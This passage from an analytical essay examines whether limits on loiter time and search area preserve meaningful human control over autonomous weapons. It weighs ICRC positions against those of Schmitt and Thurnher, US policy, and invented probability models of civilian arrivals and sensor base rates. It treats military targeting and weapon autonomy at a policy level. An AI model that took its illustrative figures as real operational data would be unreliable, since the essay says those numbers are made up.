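The idea is about ten years older than the ICRC's paper. In April 2015, Article 36, a British non-governmental organization, told diplomats at a United Nations arms-control meeting that an attack "must be bounded in time and space". The organization's papers called for a legal requirement of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit it with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

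The word "individual" matters because people apply the rules attack by attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but it feared that autonomy would stretch the notion of an attack. Suppose an army released a drone to hunt tanks across a province for a week and called this one attack. A single approval on Monday would formally cover a strike on Sunday, 200 kilometres away. The army could say that a person had approved every attack, but this would mean very little. The ICRC later made a similar point about proportionality, saying that even where a state weighs the advantage of an attack as a whole, the attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

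Article 36 listed four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon's effects:

- a longer period of operation
- a wider area
- broader "proxy indicators", meaning sensor patterns that stand in for a lawful target
- surroundings that contain more people and objects matching those patterns

The last item, which some states call a cluttered environment, is easy to confuse with rate of change. A depot with 300 parked lorries is cluttered but may stay the same all night, while a country road may be empty for most of the day and still change completely in five minutes. The 2015 list left out rate of change, which the ICRC's argument depends on because the passage of time would weaken an assessment much less if nothing changed.

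*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes a distance "in time, space and understanding" between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. Hours, days, weeks or even months may pass between activating the weapon and the strike, and the user may be unsure where in the area the strike will happen. Both gaps make the consequences harder to predict, and the study calls this loss of understanding "cognitive distancing".

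This kind of distance differs from physical distance. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may sit thousands of kilometres from a target but watch it on a screen until the missile hits. The commander of the searching drone may be only five kilometres from the tank and know much less about it.

Boulanin and colleagues treat the "continuing validity" of the user's assumptions as fundamental to whether the attack is lawful. They count changes between programming and activation as relevant, before the loiter time has started. A target profile can be years older than the photographs. If an army sold its old troop carriers to farmers last winter, a profile from the year before would be out of date at launch, however short the search.

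Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether technology could solve these problems. Some thought that sufficiently sophisticated weapons would need less human control during an attack, while others thought that the law required people to make judgments whatever the weapon could do. According to the study, both groups still accepted three kinds of practical control: limits on the weapon, including its time and area of operation; limits on the environment; and human supervision or intervention. A person can therefore support limits on loiter time as a remedy for poor technology without believing that the law will always require them.

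The three kinds of control can partly replace one another. If circumstances could change after activation, Boulanin and colleagues would require users to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene, except in the most static and predictable conditions. A supervisor who can see the buses may be able to correct an outdated assessment. But people's attention drifts when they watch automatic systems for long periods. A longer search may therefore weaken the supervision that would otherwise make up for its length.

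### Why a short search isn't enough

Roff and Moyes's briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) starts from the premises that people broadly regard a machine applying force without any human control as unacceptable, and that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't control in any substantive sense. Limits on time and area can make a sound judgment possible, but somebody still has to make it. Suppose a screen shows one field as clear, and the commander releases a drone over it for thirty seconds without looking at any pictures. The time is short and the area is tiny, but on Roff and Moyes's view she hasn't exercised control.

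The Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarizes the legal scholar Maya Brehm's argument that people must limit every attack appropriately in time and space and also keep enough control to notice changing circumstances and adjust in time. She calls for "active and constant control over every individual attack". The commander's drone would not meet this requirement even with a ten-minute search, because the commander can't observe or recall it. Under the ICRC's proposals, by contrast, self-destruction can sometimes replace the ability to intervene.

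Brehm is less restrictive than the ICRC about targets. She sees some scope for lawful use against people because the law of war permits attacks on combatants based on their status. She also stresses that the law of war would never be the only law that applies, and often not the main one. Human rights law, which governs the use of force in policing, would also apply, so a bounded search that is lawful on a battlefield might be unlawful elsewhere.

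Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for every weapon and mission. They want people to serve, among other roles, as a fail-safe that stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. In separate work with co-authors, which Boulanin and colleagues adapt, Amoroso distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the highest level, people deliberate about the target before every use of force. At the second, they choose from a list of targets the weapon provides, and at the third, they approve a target the weapon has selected. At the lowest, the weapon selects and strikes a target unless a person vetoes the strike. The jammed drone falls below all four levels. If the right level varies with the mission, the acceptable loiter time presumably does too, and a single time limit for both a naval gun and a drone over a market town makes little sense.

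Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 to find what different proposals had in common. The resulting framework has five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a task), context control, predictability and accountability. Limits on time and area fit most naturally under context control. Kwik links context control to predictability, since users who control the context can better predict what the weapon will do. Users can also predict this better if they know more about the weapon and its environment. If so, an army that knew its drone and the district extremely well could perhaps allow a longer search than an army that knew neither, with no less control overall.

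Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control at the point of use. Good design and testing may show that the drone recognizes tanks reliably, but the engineers can't know whether the market will be open when it finds a tank.

### From less control to too little

Article 36 lists factors that leave the user with less control and concludes that an attack must "therefore" be sufficiently contained. The list shows that, other things being equal, a two-hour search leaves less control than a one-hour search, and a one-hour search leaves less than a ten-minute one. It doesn't show that any of these searches leaves too little control, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the list alone. The ICRC's claim about growing change has the same problem. If the reliability of an assessment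 falls gradually, there is no particular minute at which the commander's judgment stops governing the strike.

The principle of "meaningful human control" doesn't settle how long a search may last. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, a law article, describes the principle as immensely popular with states, and with both supporters and sceptics of a ban, but finds no consensus on what "meaningful" requires. Boulanin and colleagues say that the permissible duration and area depend on factors such as the nature of the weapon and its location. That is sensible advice, but a commander couldn't use it to recognize a search that was too long.

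The lack of an exact boundary is not a serious problem by itself. Some attacks are plainly excessive and others plainly aren't, even though nobody can say which additional civilian death would make an attack excessive. It is harder to say where even a rough boundary comes from, since the passage of time doesn't provide one.

People who hold this view can answer that the boundary comes from the commander's duty. Her confidence may fall gradually as she considers longer searches, but she must either release the drone or not. The ICRC wants a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that the weapon's use won't amount to an indiscriminate attack. Boulanin and colleagues similarly require "reasonable certainty" about its effects in the place where she uses it. Once the search is long and large enough, she can no longer honestly claim either. In the extreme case, where a weapon's effects are unpredictable,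 the ICRC compares using it to blind firing, which is unlawful.

This answer also means that the boundary applies when the commander approves the search, rather than somewhere between 6.00 and 7.40, because proportionality in law depends on what she could reasonably foresee when she decided. Her launch doesn't become disproportionate in retrospect if families flee onto the road for a reason that nobody could have predicted. But she was wrong to approve a search lasting until eight if she should have foreseen at six that the district might look completely different by half past seven. The law therefore limits the search she may approve, although her duty to cancel, where feasible, continues afterwards.

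The commander still has to know how much certainty is reasonable. The ICRC gives no percentage and says that judgments about what counts as a military objective can't be reduced entirely to a formula. But the level of certainty she requires greatly affects how long she can rely on a sighting. In the earlier model of the borrowed van, a commander who demanded 99% confidence that it was still carrying troops could rely on a perfect sighting for little more than a minute, compared with about six minutes at 95% and about thirteen at 90%. For a tank, with an equally invented one-in-a-thousand chance of change per hour, 99% would allow ten hours and 90% more than four days. The facts determine how fast confidence falls, but people have to decide how much error to accept, and the argument about time and area can't settle that.

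Perhaps the best reply is that a real district often has clearer boundaries than these smooth curves suggest. An assessment that the town square is empty may stay accurate until just before seven, then become wrong within minutes when the market opens. The risk to civilians also jumps when the search area first includes a village. The commander could list the strikes she would refuse and work out when and where each one becomes reasonably foreseeable. She might then decide to end the search at 6.45 and keep the drone a kilometre from the clinic. She would have reasons for both limits without relying on a universal number of minutes.

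This reply makes the ICRC's case more convincing, but it also makes time and area less fundamental. The commander limits the time and area of the search because of what she expects to happen in the district. If she could keep civilians away by some other means, the same reasoning might allow her a longer search. When she doesn't know the timetable or can't observe the district, short and narrow limits are a crude but useful substitute for knowledge.

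Some critics would reject any attempt to set a boundary by time and area. On one ethical view that Boulanin and colleagues describe, a person must reason about every use of force and remain free to hold fire, even out of mercy when the law would permit the strike. Applied strictly, this view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, perhaps with an exception for those that attack uninhabited military objects such as incoming missiles. It draws a clear line, but the line doesn't depend on loiter time or search area. A thirty-second search would be as unacceptable as a two-hour search, because nobody chose the target in either case. Relying on limits of time and area to preserve human control means accepting that a person can judge a strike without choosing its target.

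## The case that an assessment made before launch can hold for a whole mission

Suppose the commander releases the same drone over a hundred square kilometres of desert that contains an enemy tank company but no roads, wells or houses. She can't say where any tank will be at 7.40, but she hardly needs to, because there will be no civilian buildings near it. One judgment at six o'clock covers every strike the drone could make. Several military lawyers argue from cases like this one that a commander who knows the area and the weapon can reasonably decide before activation that every likely strike will be lawful, and that her decision can remain valid for hours.

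Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then teaching at the US Naval War College, set out much of the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They were answering Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organization that had recently concluded that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to follow the rules on distinction and proportionality. They think Human Rights Watch confused the legality of a weapon with the legality of a particular use. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner. Schmitt and Thurnher think nearly all autonomous weapon systems are like the rifle.

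They compare autonomous weapon systems with the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing Scuds at cities was unlawful because the missiles could not reliably hit any military objectives there. Firing them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon system that can't tell a tank from a bus has lawful uses. An army could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

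The commander doesn't need a claim this strong, since her drone can recognize armoured vehicles. The claim also shows how much the argument depends on location, because in the desert example civilians are protected only by their absence and not by any feature of the weapon. A more recent article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), also defends these weapons by pointing to how armed forces develop and deploy them, and argues that critics define them too broadly.

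### What a reasonable commander could expect

Under the legal test, whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker reasonably expected at the time of the decision. Schmitt and Thurnher give an example in which an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians and it unpredictably kills fifteen. If five deaths were not excessive for the military advantage expected, the attack was proportionate, and the other ten deaths don't change that. By the same test, an attacker who expected fifteen deaths for a trivial gain broke the rule even if the street turned out to be empty.

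The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić of crimes during the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The reasonable-commander test considerably strengthens the case for advance assessment. The commander has to show that a reasonable commander with her photographs, reports and knowledge of the area would not have expected harm out of proportion to the gain. She doesn't have to prove that no family will cross the desert before eight. The test also focuses on her rather than on the machine. Schmitt opened a separate reply to Human Rights Watch with the old saying that a sword is never a killer but a tool in the killer's hands.

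But the test doesn't excuse carelessness. Using a photograph reasonably includes asking how old it is and how long the commander will have to rely on it. Schmitt and Thurnher give a related example. If a weapon has a sensor that can distinguish military from civilian aircraft, an attacker who leaves it switched off where airliners might be flying acts unlawfully. They quote the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who thought the key to an indiscriminate attack was the attacker's "nonchalant state of mind".

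They also insist that the law can't hold autonomous weapon systems to a stricter standard than weapons that people operate. Pilots already fire at aircraft beyond their sight, and the US Navy's Phoenix missile had a range of more than 100 nautical miles. In 1994, American F-15 pilots made a close pass by two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, which is fair evidence that a later judgment isn't always a better one. The Phoenix is weaker evidence that a judgment can hold through a two-hour search, because the missile reached its target within minutes and the aircrew had picked out which aircraft to attack.

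### Precautions before the sortie

Planners of air attacks have always taken many of their precautions hours ahead. They study the target, choose a bomb and fuse, set the time and direction of the attack, and tell the crew when to return without dropping the bomb. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is closely associated with the idea that planners could sometimes take precautions for an autonomous sortie in the same way, by deciding beforehand where, when and for what the weapon will search. The ICRC's journal published his article on remote attack in its 2012 issue *New technologies and warfare*. The same issue included an overview of new weapons by the engineer Alan Backstrom and the Australian military lawyer Ian Henderson.

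The idea fits the wording of the law, since the rules on precautions apply to people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them. But a precaution taken at five o'clock protects someone at eight only if the facts behind it are still roughly true. A bomber crew can turn back if they find a crowd at the target, but the planners of the jammed drone's sortie have to foresee the crowd.

Commanders also have to know their weapon, which is why legal reviews of new weapons, the subject Backstrom and Henderson wrote about, depend so much on engineering. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one tracked excavator in 200 for a tank. In a desert without excavators, this error rate hardly matters. If the drone flies over 40 of them at building sites around a town, and the errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank. A commander who knows the error rate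 exactly can still make a bad forecast if she doesn't know how many excavators are there.

### Desert, open sea and a guarded zone

The earlier model of unseen civilian arrivals gives a rough way to compare settings. With an average of r arrivals per hour over the whole search area, the chance of at least one reaches 5% after a time

T = −ln(0.95)/r ≈ 0.051/r

The commander's farming district had two such arrivals an hour, so T is about a minute and a half. That rate and the others in the table are invented, but they differ so much between settings that better figures would probably leave the extremes far apart.

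| Setting | Unseen civilian arrivals | 5% chance of at least one after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fenced and guarded district, 100 km² | one in 1,000 hours | 51 hours |
| Empty desert, 100 km² | one in 500 hours | 26 hours |
| Open sea, 10,000 km² | one in 3.1 hours | 10 minutes |
| Farming district, 100 km² | two an hour | 1.5 minutes |
| Town centre, 1 km² | sixty an hour | 3 seconds |

In the desert, civilians almost never arrive, and a working tank almost never stops being a military objective. The tank can move as fast there as anywhere else, and at 40 km/h it crosses the whole search area in fifteen minutes, but a strike in one part of the desert would harm no more civilians than a strike in another. An assessment can therefore hold even when the target moves a long way, if the risk to civilians is the same throughout the search area.

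A tank crew can surrender as quickly in an empty desert as in a town. A strike can also lose its value because of events elsewhere. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves recognize that value depends on time. In their example, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians. The attack yields a greater advantage early in a war than it would once the enemy's forces are in disarray, although the building and the expected deaths are the same. They use the example to explain why military advantage would be hard for a machine to gauge, but a person who has to gauge it hours ahead has the same problem.

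The open sea does worse in the table than one might expect, partly because the search area is a hundred times larger. Suppose that away from the shipping lanes there is one civilian vessel per 10,000 km², travelling at 25 km/h. A new vessel has to come in across the edge of the search area, so arrivals depend on the length of the edge. For vessels with density ρ and speed v, heading in random directions, the number crossing into an area with perimeter P each hour is

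ρvP/π

A square with sides of 100 km has a perimeter of 400 km, which gives about 0.32 arrivals an hour. Doubling the sides would quadruple the area but only double the arrivals. A large search area is therefore less of a problem at sea than in a town, where people can also come out of houses in the middle of the area.

How much those vessels matter depends on the target profile. With one vessel per 10,000 km², there is only about a 0.03% chance that one is within a kilometre of a warship at any given moment, if their positions are unrelated. A weapon that reliably recognizes warships could therefore search for a long time with little danger to anyone else. A weapon that attacks any large hull endangers every ship that arrives, and more ships arrive the longer the mission lasts. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an American project for an uncrewed vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90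 days, although its designers intended, at least at first, that a person would approve any attack. Over 90 days, nearly 690 civilian vessels would enter the square of sea in this example, and an assessment that relied only on the sea being empty would be wrong by the end of the first day.

In a guarded zone, people create the conditions that exist naturally in the desert. Suppose that soldiers clear the farming district of civilians and build a fence around it that keeps out 99 of every 100 people who would have entered. Unseen arrivals fall from two an hour to one in 50 hours, and T rises to about two and a half hours. If guards also notice 95% of the people who get through, and can stop the weapon when they do, the rate falls to one in 1,000 hours. But if jamming cuts their link to the weapon, T drops back to about two and a half hours, even though the guards can still see who has come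 in.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that empty places don't stay empty. They write that a weapon that can't reliably distinguish civilians must be capable of geographical restriction, either because its range and endurance are limited or because an operator has programmed its boundaries. They add that autonomous weapon systems must "arguably" be capable of a time limit as well, because "few areas are always completely devoid of civilians or civilian objects". It is hard to see why they hesitate, since a boundary stops the weapon from reaching civilians outside the area, but only a time limit deals with civilians who walk in while it is searching. If the law requires that such a weapon can be restricted to an area, it probably also requires that its operation can be limited in time, at least where nobody can keep people out or switch the weapon off.

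### The same weapon over a town

The two sides agree about some weapons used in towns. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon designed to attack people in urban areas is unlawful in itself if it can't distinguish combatants from civilians. So a commander can't defend using such a weapon in a town by saying that she studied the area carefully first.

A better test is a drone that recognizes tanks without error. Over the market town, it would never mistake a bus for a tank, so the commander could answer the question about distinction hours ahead. She would still have to forecast who would be near the tank when the drone strikes. With sixty unseen arrivals an hour in one square kilometre, the assumption that nobody new has come would be reliable for only about three seconds. Stopping the search before the market opens would reduce this problem, but the assessment would then hold only for the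 quiet hours.

A commander could also make the advance assessment hold for the whole mission by making it pessimistic. She could assume that the square is full all day and that destroying the tank would bring the smallest advantage she can foresee. If the strike would be proportionate even on those assumptions, people coming and going in the square can't make it disproportionate.

Few strikes would pass a proportionality assessment that had to hold for the whole mission. If the square may hold 300 people, a drone strike on one tank would probably fail. A strike on a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded city might pass, but the launcher's value as a target would fall sharply once it had fired, so the commander couldn't assume the high value for two hours. Even if a strike at the busiest hour would be proportionate, the rules on precautions may require her to wait if she could feasibly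 destroy the tank when the square was empty, and a drone that dives on the first match can't wait.

Schmitt and Thurnher point out that some sensors could watch a target for a long time and let the weapon strike when the risk to civilians was low. They also think software could carry out something like the standard American estimate of civilian harm, because that method uses objective data, though someone would still have to weigh the harm against the military advantage. Loiter time would then help to protect civilians. But this is a different argument from the one about advance assessment, because the weapon would rely on what its sensors detected at the scene instead of what the commander knew before launch.

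### What American policy requires

US policy leaves the length of a search to the commander. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires enough testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The same clause covers other environmental and operational constraints. If the weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The commander's drone can't reach an operator through the jamming, so it would have to end the engagement.

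The 2012 edition of the department's policy, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, named a timeframe but no area. They thought a limit on area was necessary and a limit on time only arguably so. The 2023 edition names both.

The clause sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intends to hunt submarines across an ocean for 90 days satisfies it if the weapon stops after 90 days and stays in that ocean. The clause requires the weapon to keep to her plan, but other rules govern whether the plan is sensible, including the directive's requirement that people who authorize or operate these weapons do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The time and area limits also would not have prevented the drone's 7.40 strike among the villagers' cars, since the drone was inside the district and had twenty minutes left. To prevent the strike, the commander would have needed to set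 a further constraint, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and the drone would have needed sensors that could apply it.

The directive's approval process does consider where a weapon will be used. With some exceptions, mainly for supervised defensive systems, the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and requires senior approval again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its intended operational environment differs so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Officials who had approved a tank-hunting drone for the desert would therefore probably have to review a version adapted for towns. This gives some protection against carrying an assumption from one place to another, but the process works over months and can't account for a market that opens during a mission.

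The 2023 edition is probably still in force, but its replacement is overdue. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new edition and called for annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department with concerns about a revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early October there was no public report of a new edition.

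### How far foresight shrinks

The ICRC can accept the reasonable-commander test and still reject much of what its opponents conclude from it. On the ICRC's view, more relevant changes can happen during a longer mission, so a commander can foresee less of it at activation. A commander can meet the test despite a single surprise, but if she launches a month-long search over farmland, she can certainly predict that some families will turn up, even if she can't predict which ones. The more surprises she should expect, the less she can reasonably claim to be satisfied about every likely strike.

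This reply is right about recent information, but a commander can still foresee something once that information is out of date. In the model of the borrowed van, the chance that the van was still carrying troops fell towards a base rate of 9% and then levelled off. A forecast about civilians changes in much the same way. After enough hours, the morning's photographs no longer help, and the commander has to rely on what is normal for the area. If almost nobody ever crosses the desert, she never depended much on the photographs, and the tenth hour of the search may be little riskier than the second. The town is normally crowded, so the advance assessment fails there as soon as the photographs stop being useful.

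War can also change what is normal. A desert that nobody crossed in peacetime may become an escape route once fighting closes the main road, and a commander who relied on last year's traffic would miss it. So even in the favourable settings, an assessment shouldn't last indefinitely, because the pattern of life could change over weeks, or in one afternoon if a city falls.

Much of the dispute disappears once the setting is specified. The ICRC wants armed forces to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, so it has little reason to object to the length of a two-hour search for tanks in an empty, bounded desert. Schmitt and Thurnher would not defend a weapon that can't distinguish trucks on a road full of families. They and the ICRC still disagree about targeting people, whatever the setting. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while Schmitt and Thurnher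 expect software that recognizes individuals to make strikes against specified people more accurate.

The farming district is a harder case. Suppose the commander excludes the town, the villages and the road, with a wide margin around each, and keeps 70 km² of fields where unseen arrivals are a tenth as frequent as her average for the whole district. The chance of at least one arrival in the fields reaches 5% after 22 minutes, but the chance that someone has newly arrived within 100 metres of a randomly placed strike at 7.40 is only about 0.01%. The true figure could be many times higher if families and tanks are drawn to the same places, but a reasonable commander might still accept that risk for a valuable target. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, she could make that judgment and defend it afterwards. The ICRC would tell her that fields where families may turn up aren't free of civilians,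 and that she should first look for a weapon she could call back.

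## The case that fresh information matters more than elapsed time

When the drone dived at 7.40, the commander's photographs were 130 minutes old, and a vehicle driving at 40 km/h could have covered 87 km in that time. But the drone's own camera had the tank in view throughout the dive. If the dive took nine seconds (an invented figure), the same vehicle could have moved only 100 metres during it. So perhaps an old assessment does no harm, however long ago the commander released the drone, as long as the weapon's sensors or a supervisor with a live picture renewed it just before the strike.

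### A last look before impact

Air forces already check targets again after approving them. The ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* describes an air strike on a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Planners approve the compound before take-off, and the crew then typically tracks it to update their information and confirm that it is still the right target. The operator cannot see the compound and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and earlier checks by other people.

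Armed forces accept some strikes in which the target is checked even less after launch. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that a cruise missile may fly for several hours and its controllers may have no live picture of the target just before impact. They rely on knowing the type of target and roughly who is likely to be near it. A drone whose camera examines a tank nine seconds before impact has fresher information than that. With some missiles, people can update the targeting judgment themselves. Controllers can redirect the American Block IV Tomahawk in flight through a communications link.

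The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, describes a guided bomb, then under development, that uses radar and infrared sensors to find and identify targets and to refine its aim. In the paper, the United States also expects better software to let planners assess the likely effects of a strike "more quickly and more often". If the commander's staff could have made a new estimate every ten minutes, they would have had about ten chances to notice a change between the drone's release and its strike, but the jamming would have kept them from sending the drone an update.

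The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. He expects them to have better sensors than people, including radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources much faster. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire and look again when a target's identity is uncertain, which soldiers under threat often can't do.

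Arkin also argues that people can have fresh information and still misuse it. Under stress, they may interpret what they see to fit what they already believe, which he calls "scenario fulfillment". He cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A supervisor with a live picture could make the same mistake if she had been expecting since six o'clock to find tanks on the road.

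Arkin was writing in 2013 about machines that didn't yet exist. His group had tested a prototype only in simulation, and the unsolved problems he listed included recognizing targets on the spot and recognizing people who are wounded or surrendering. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the first problem is less serious. But Arkin expected success only in narrow, well-defined situations, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

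Others think a commander can sometimes do without fresh information. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reject both requirements. They write that people have attacked targets without a live picture since at least the invention of the catapult, and have never been able to call back a thrown rock. They instead ask armed forces to design and test the weapon and train its operators so that people can control it effectively. They also ask that the people using it make a conscious decision, with enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. The six o'clock assessment might provide enough information for an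 attack on tanks in an empty desert, but it probably doesn't in the farming district, so a good deal depends there on how much the drone's sensors can add.

### How much a match proves

In an invented example, an enemy paints an orange stripe on the trucks it borrows to carry troops and washes it off when it returns them. A sensor that detects the stripe recognizes 95% of valid targets and wrongly accepts 10% of other trucks. If 780 of 1,000 trucks are carrying troops, the sensor accepts 741 of them and 22 of the other 220, so about 97% of the trucks it accepts are valid targets. If only 190 are carrying troops, it accepts about 181 of them and 81 of the others, and the share of valid targets falls to 69%.

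The sensor is equally good in both cases, and its picture is equally fresh. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of candidate objects that were valid targets to begin with. The 78% and 19% come from the earlier model of the borrowed van, after half an hour and four hours respectively. A match multiplies the odds that a truck is a valid target by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so the match's reliability still depends on the odds beforehand.

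If the enemy stops painting the stripe, a borrowed truck looks like any other truck, and the sensor accepts 95% of both. The sensor is still accurate in that it rarely misses a truck, but a match now multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or one, leaving them unchanged.

| Trucks carrying troops before the check | Among accepted trucks, with a stripe | Among accepted trucks, without a stripe |
| --- | --- | --- |
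| 78% | 97% | 78% |
| 19% | 69% | 19% |

Without the stripe, the fresh picture would not correct any mistakes. The commander could instead tell the drone to attack only trucks towing artillery, which civilian trucks don't do. This sign would be reliable, but the drone would ignore nearly all trucks carrying troops, because most of them don't tow artillery either.

Even with the stripe, the sensor's rate of wrong acceptances would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7% to make up for four hours of change and bring the 69% back up to 97%. If the sensor's errors were independent, a second match would raise the 69% to 95%. But if a farmer's truck also has an orange stripe, the sensor will probably make the same mistake every time. A different kind of sensor might help more than another look with the same one.

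The 95% and 10% can also change with conditions. The ICRC says that users have to understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures could affect the sensor. If smoke raised the rate of wrong acceptances from 10% to 30%, the share of matches that are correct would fall from 69% to 43%.

The search area also changes the base rate. Suppose the fields contain eight tanks and two tracked excavators, and the sensor has the same error rates for these. About 97% of its matches in the fields would be tanks. If the commander adds building sites with thirty more excavators, only eight of the forty candidates are tanks. The share of matches that are tanks then drops to 70%, even though she hasn't waited longer or used an older picture.

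This is also why experience with homing missiles doesn't carry over easily to searching drones. Before a German submarine crew fired a Zaunkönig torpedo in the Second World War, they had already found a ship and aimed at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of the ship's propeller. Modern missiles that lock on after launch work in a similar way. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the people who fire them try to make sure that only the intended target is in the sensor's field of view when it switches on, and they limit its search time for the same reason. This brings the base rate close to 100% before the sensor makes any judgment. A drone that searches a whole district gets much less help of this kind. In a 2016 CNAS brief, Scharre and Kelley Sayler say that a weapon free to select its own targets over a wide area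 raises new legal, ethical and safety questions.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) lists factors that affect whether a person may reasonably rely on a machine's judgment that something is a military objective. They include how often the machine misidentifies civilian objects as targets, whether the operator gives its judgment the right weight alongside other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. In the example that supports reliance, the machine makes few such errors and intelligence reports independently suggest the same threat. In the example that weighs against it, the machine makes many errors, other evidence contradicts its judgment and the decision is not urgent, so the person should look for more information before striking.

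That is sensible, and the other evidence serves the same purpose as the base rate. But the United States wrote this test for a person who sees the machine's result and then decides whether to strike, and nobody does that for the jammed drone at 7.40. The paper says that a weapon may also lawfully attack targets its commander didn't know about at activation, if it is reliable enough and she has judged the risk to civilians. It recommends monitoring and self-deactivation as further precautions.

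### What a camera can't renew

A camera can show where the tank is now and whether it still looks like a tank. A radio receiver can tell whether an enemy radar is still transmitting. Sensors can also detect people near the target, which may be the most useful information they can update because civilian presence changes so quickly. But they will miss people inside a house or under trees. If a family of four is sheltering in a barn, the sensor will probably miss all four, so even a high detection rate for people in the open is little evidence that it would detect them.

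Other parts of the assessment aren't visible. A truck outside a school may be waiting for soldiers or for children. A bridge looks the same whether or not the enemy plans to cross it tonight. Sometimes a sensor can detect informative clues, such as soldiers climbing into the truck. But engineers can't list every innocent reason for a truck to stop near a barracks.

Military advantage isn't visible on camera either. The commander could not have learned from a close-up of the tank that the enemy had called off its afternoon attack.

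Even a perfect sensor could not settle whether the harm would be excessive. It might report that four people are within 100 metres of the tank and will probably die, but the commander would still have to decide whether destroying the tank was worth four deaths. She could set a limit in advance, say two deaths, and the drone could apply it to an up-to-date count of people. But she would have chosen that limit at six o'clock, when she thought the tank was about to attack, so her judgment about how many deaths were acceptable would be 100 minutes old when the drone applied it.

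### One supervisor and many drones

A human supervisor can update more of a targeting judgment than a sensor can. With a working link to the drone, the commander could call off a strike that looked good on her screen if a scout reported that buses were coming or headquarters told her the enemy was retreating. She could also reconsider how many deaths would be acceptable.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with technical experts, lists what a supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so, such as a communications link. All three become harder to provide as the search grows.

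A live picture shows only where the camera points. If the drone's camera covers one square kilometre at a time, the commander sees 1% of the district. At half past six, the drone might be over the southern fields while the buses come in from the north. She would need about a hundred cameras to watch the whole district at once, and she couldn't pay attention to a hundred screens.

Time runs short in a similar way. Suppose she supervises several drones. Six times an hour, each one finds a possible target, sends her a picture and strikes twenty seconds later unless she vetoes the strike. She needs fifteen seconds to judge a picture, so ten drones would take up only fifteen minutes of her attention in an hour. But the pictures arrive at random, and about 26% of them would come within ten seconds of a picture from another drone, too close together for her to examine both properly. With forty drones,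 the pictures would take up the whole hour, even if they arrived at regular intervals and she never got tired.

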